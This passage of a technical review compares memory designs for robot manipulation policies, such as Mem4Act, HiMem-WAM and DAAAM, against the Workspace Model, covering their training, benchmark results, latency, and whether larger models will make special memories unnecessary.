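Greater capacity alone did not solve the problem. The system succeeded in 40% of attempts with 128 vectors, 44% with 256 and 50% with 512, but the rate dropped to 43% with 1,024.

Training begins with the memory alone. It has to hold enough information to answer questions such as "What's the next step?" and to let a decoder reconstruct the DINOv3 features of up to 16 earlier images. The reconstruction task resembles the Workspace Model's training, except that the decoder reconstructs the features of every patch in an image instead of a few marked ones. Fixed rules generate the questions from labels that divide each demonstration into steps. The benchmarks include these labels, and the team added them to the real robot's recordings.

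The two exercises complement each other. Training on movements alone gave 31.5% on RoboMME. Adding the questions raised this to 43%, adding the image features instead raised it to 45%, and adding both raised it to 50%.

In the second stage, the memory and the policy train together. Zhang and colleagues varied how fast the memory could change during this stage, and also replaced the robot's history with one from another attempt at the same task:

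| Training of the memory | Success with the right history | Success with the wrong history |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the policy from the start | 33% | 17% |
| First, then frozen | 18% | 7% |
| First, then adapted slowly | 50% | 16% |
| First, then adapted at full speed | 43% | 20% |

Freezing the memory, as Dashora and colleagues do, gave by far the worst result. It probably works for them because their labels cover one task closely and their policy receives no images, so it has to learn from the token. Mem4Act's policy also receives the current images, so it can do part of its work without the memory. A general-purpose version of the Workspace Model would probably face the same problem, and slow adaptation is an obvious thing to try.

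Mem4Act also suggests why HALO gained so little from learning the questions first. HALO's two-stage version dropped the questions once it began to learn movements, whereas Mem4Act keeps them and the image reconstruction in the second stage, with a small weight.

The test with the wrong history could also show whether the Workspace Model's policy relied on its memory in the real-arm task, where every attempt began with the same arrangement.

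Mem4Act averaged 61% on RMBench. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 81.5% of 200 attempts. π0.5 without memory succeeded in 28%, and GPT-6 Astra, which had no training on the tasks, in 42.5%. Successful attempts took an average of 40 seconds with Mem4Act and 17 minutes with GPT-6 Astra. Mem4Act's tasks are much more varied than the Workspace tests, but far shorter than HALO's stove task.

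The system takes 335 milliseconds to plan, and π0.5 accounts for 131 of them. The memory therefore adds about 200 milliseconds, compared with 8 for the Workspace Model, although the hardware may differ. A small memory also matters less for speed when the policy is large, since adding 8 milliseconds to π0.5 would lengthen its planning time by only 6%.

### Writing only when a skill ends

A robot could also save memory by storing something only when it finishes one part of a job and starts another. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HiMem-WAM*, tried this in a *world action model*, a policy that also learns how the scene will change. The system first converts the motion between successive images into short codes. It then compares neighbouring codes and places a boundary between two skills wherever they differ enough:

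$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \hat q_{i-1}^{\,\top}\hat k_i\right) \ge \delta$$

Here $\hat q_{i-1}$ and $\hat k_i$ are vectors of length 1 that the network computes from neighbouring codes, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The value of $r_i$ ranges from 0, when the vectors point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. During the task, a planner predicts these boundaries from the current images and the memory, and a learned gate determines whether to store a new entry.

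A robot that changed skills every ten seconds would store 48 entries in eight minutes, while the Workspace encoder would accumulate 28,800 inputs. Nobody has to name the events, because the boundaries come from the motion. But the important moment doesn't always fall at a boundary. In BalanceBar, the bar tilts mid-lift, and the tilt is gone by the time the gripper has put the bar down. The stored entry also includes a summary of the planned motion, which may not record how the bar moved.

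HiMem-WAM averaged 26% on RMBench, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 61% for Mem4Act. It reached 20% on the tasks that require combining information from several moments. Sun and colleagues conclude that these tasks need stronger reasoning about the memory. Their planner is a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, so their system still runs a VLM while the robot works.

None of these three papers compares its system with the Workspace Model, and Dashora and colleagues didn't test any of the three systems. HALO and HiMem-WAM appeared in June, before the Workspace preprint. The papers used different robots, tasks and amounts of data, so their published success rates can't show which kind of memory is best.

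Dashora and colleagues leave open the comparison with text summaries and VLAs, which is also hard to judge from other work. In Shah and colleagues' simulated tests, a system with written summaries succeeded 18% of the time on average, less than half as often as HALO, and never at the stove task. On RoboMME, however, the ranking is reversed. Mem4Act scored 50%, well below the 70% of AgentMem, which keeps written notes and selected images, and the 92% of the system that uses GPT-6 Astra.

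### Where things are in a building

Another line of research at MIT gives robots a memory for places. MIT News' *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?* describes DAAAM, a system by Nicolas Gorlo, Lukas Schmid and Luca Carlone that builds a three-dimensional map as the robot moves and attaches a written description to each object. It might record that the red bicycle in a certain rack has a flat tyre. To keep up with the robot, it selects images that show several objects clearly and describes those objects together, which speeds up the work tenfold.

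When someone asks a question, a language model searches the map by meaning or location and answers within a few seconds. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (2025) reports tests on recordings of large indoor and outdoor spaces. The recordings in the longest group averaged 12.3 minutes. The system had trouble with small objects and with questions its search tools weren't suited to, such as whether the robot had been driving on the left side of the pavement.

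A wrong description can stay in such a map for a long time. *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory* (Zewe, 2026) describes a follow-up from November that compares descriptions of the same object from different viewpoints. If the descriptions conflict, the system treats the entry as uncertain and looks at more images. In one case it first described a dark object on a roof as a squirrel, then corrected this to a chimney. According to *Remember with Confidence* (2026), the system has a fixed limit on additional views and combines all the descriptions into one.

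DAAAM has to describe nearly everything because nobody knows in advance what people will ask, while the Workspace Model can keep very little because its designers already know the task. A household robot could use both. DAAAM takes a few seconds to answer, which is fast enough for choosing a room but too slow for guiding a gripper. The robot could use DAAAM's map to find the right cabinet and a small memory to keep track of which drawers it had already opened. Another goal for DAAAM is to record significant events, which would make its memory more like the Workspace Model's.

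### Will larger models make special memories unnecessary?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder, who is also one of the MEM researchers, argues that robotics will follow language models, where the amount and quality of training data have mattered more than network design since about 2019. Vedder calls this an instance of the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise.

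The argument bears on memory because of causal confusion, in which a robot can treat its last action as a reason to repeat it. Chat models trained only to imitate text had a similar fault, treating their own earlier mistakes as evidence. According to Vedder, reinforcement learning mostly removed this fault from language models, because they scored badly when they built on their errors. Vedder expects robots to improve in the same way, by practising in simulations built from real scenes. If such training also taught a policy to ignore the irrelevant parts of a long history, nobody would need to mark the relevant ones.

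GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboMME support this view. The model was not specially trained to act as a memory, yet the system built around it did far better than the purpose-built designs. But Vedder also describes robotics as "science rich and data poor", since robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from.

Dashora and colleagues start from that shortage. They argue that robot data are hard to collect and that computation on a working robot must stay limited, but that developers can use far more during training. Labelling 272 demonstrations with a VLM extracts more information from the same recordings.

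So far, the large systems have also used special memories. Huh and colleagues still give GPT-6 Astra stored images and a model of the room, and the designers of MEM had to decide what to keep as video and what as text. In a talk about MEM, *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) lists longer histories and the right way to compress memory among the unsolved problems.

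Larger models are more likely to replace the hand-written questions than to replace the small encoder. They could choose what to mark, but they would still be slow to answer, and each extra minute of history would add to the computation needed to look back. Better large models would therefore be better teachers for a Workspace Model, at least for jobs that a robot repeats often enough to justify the training.
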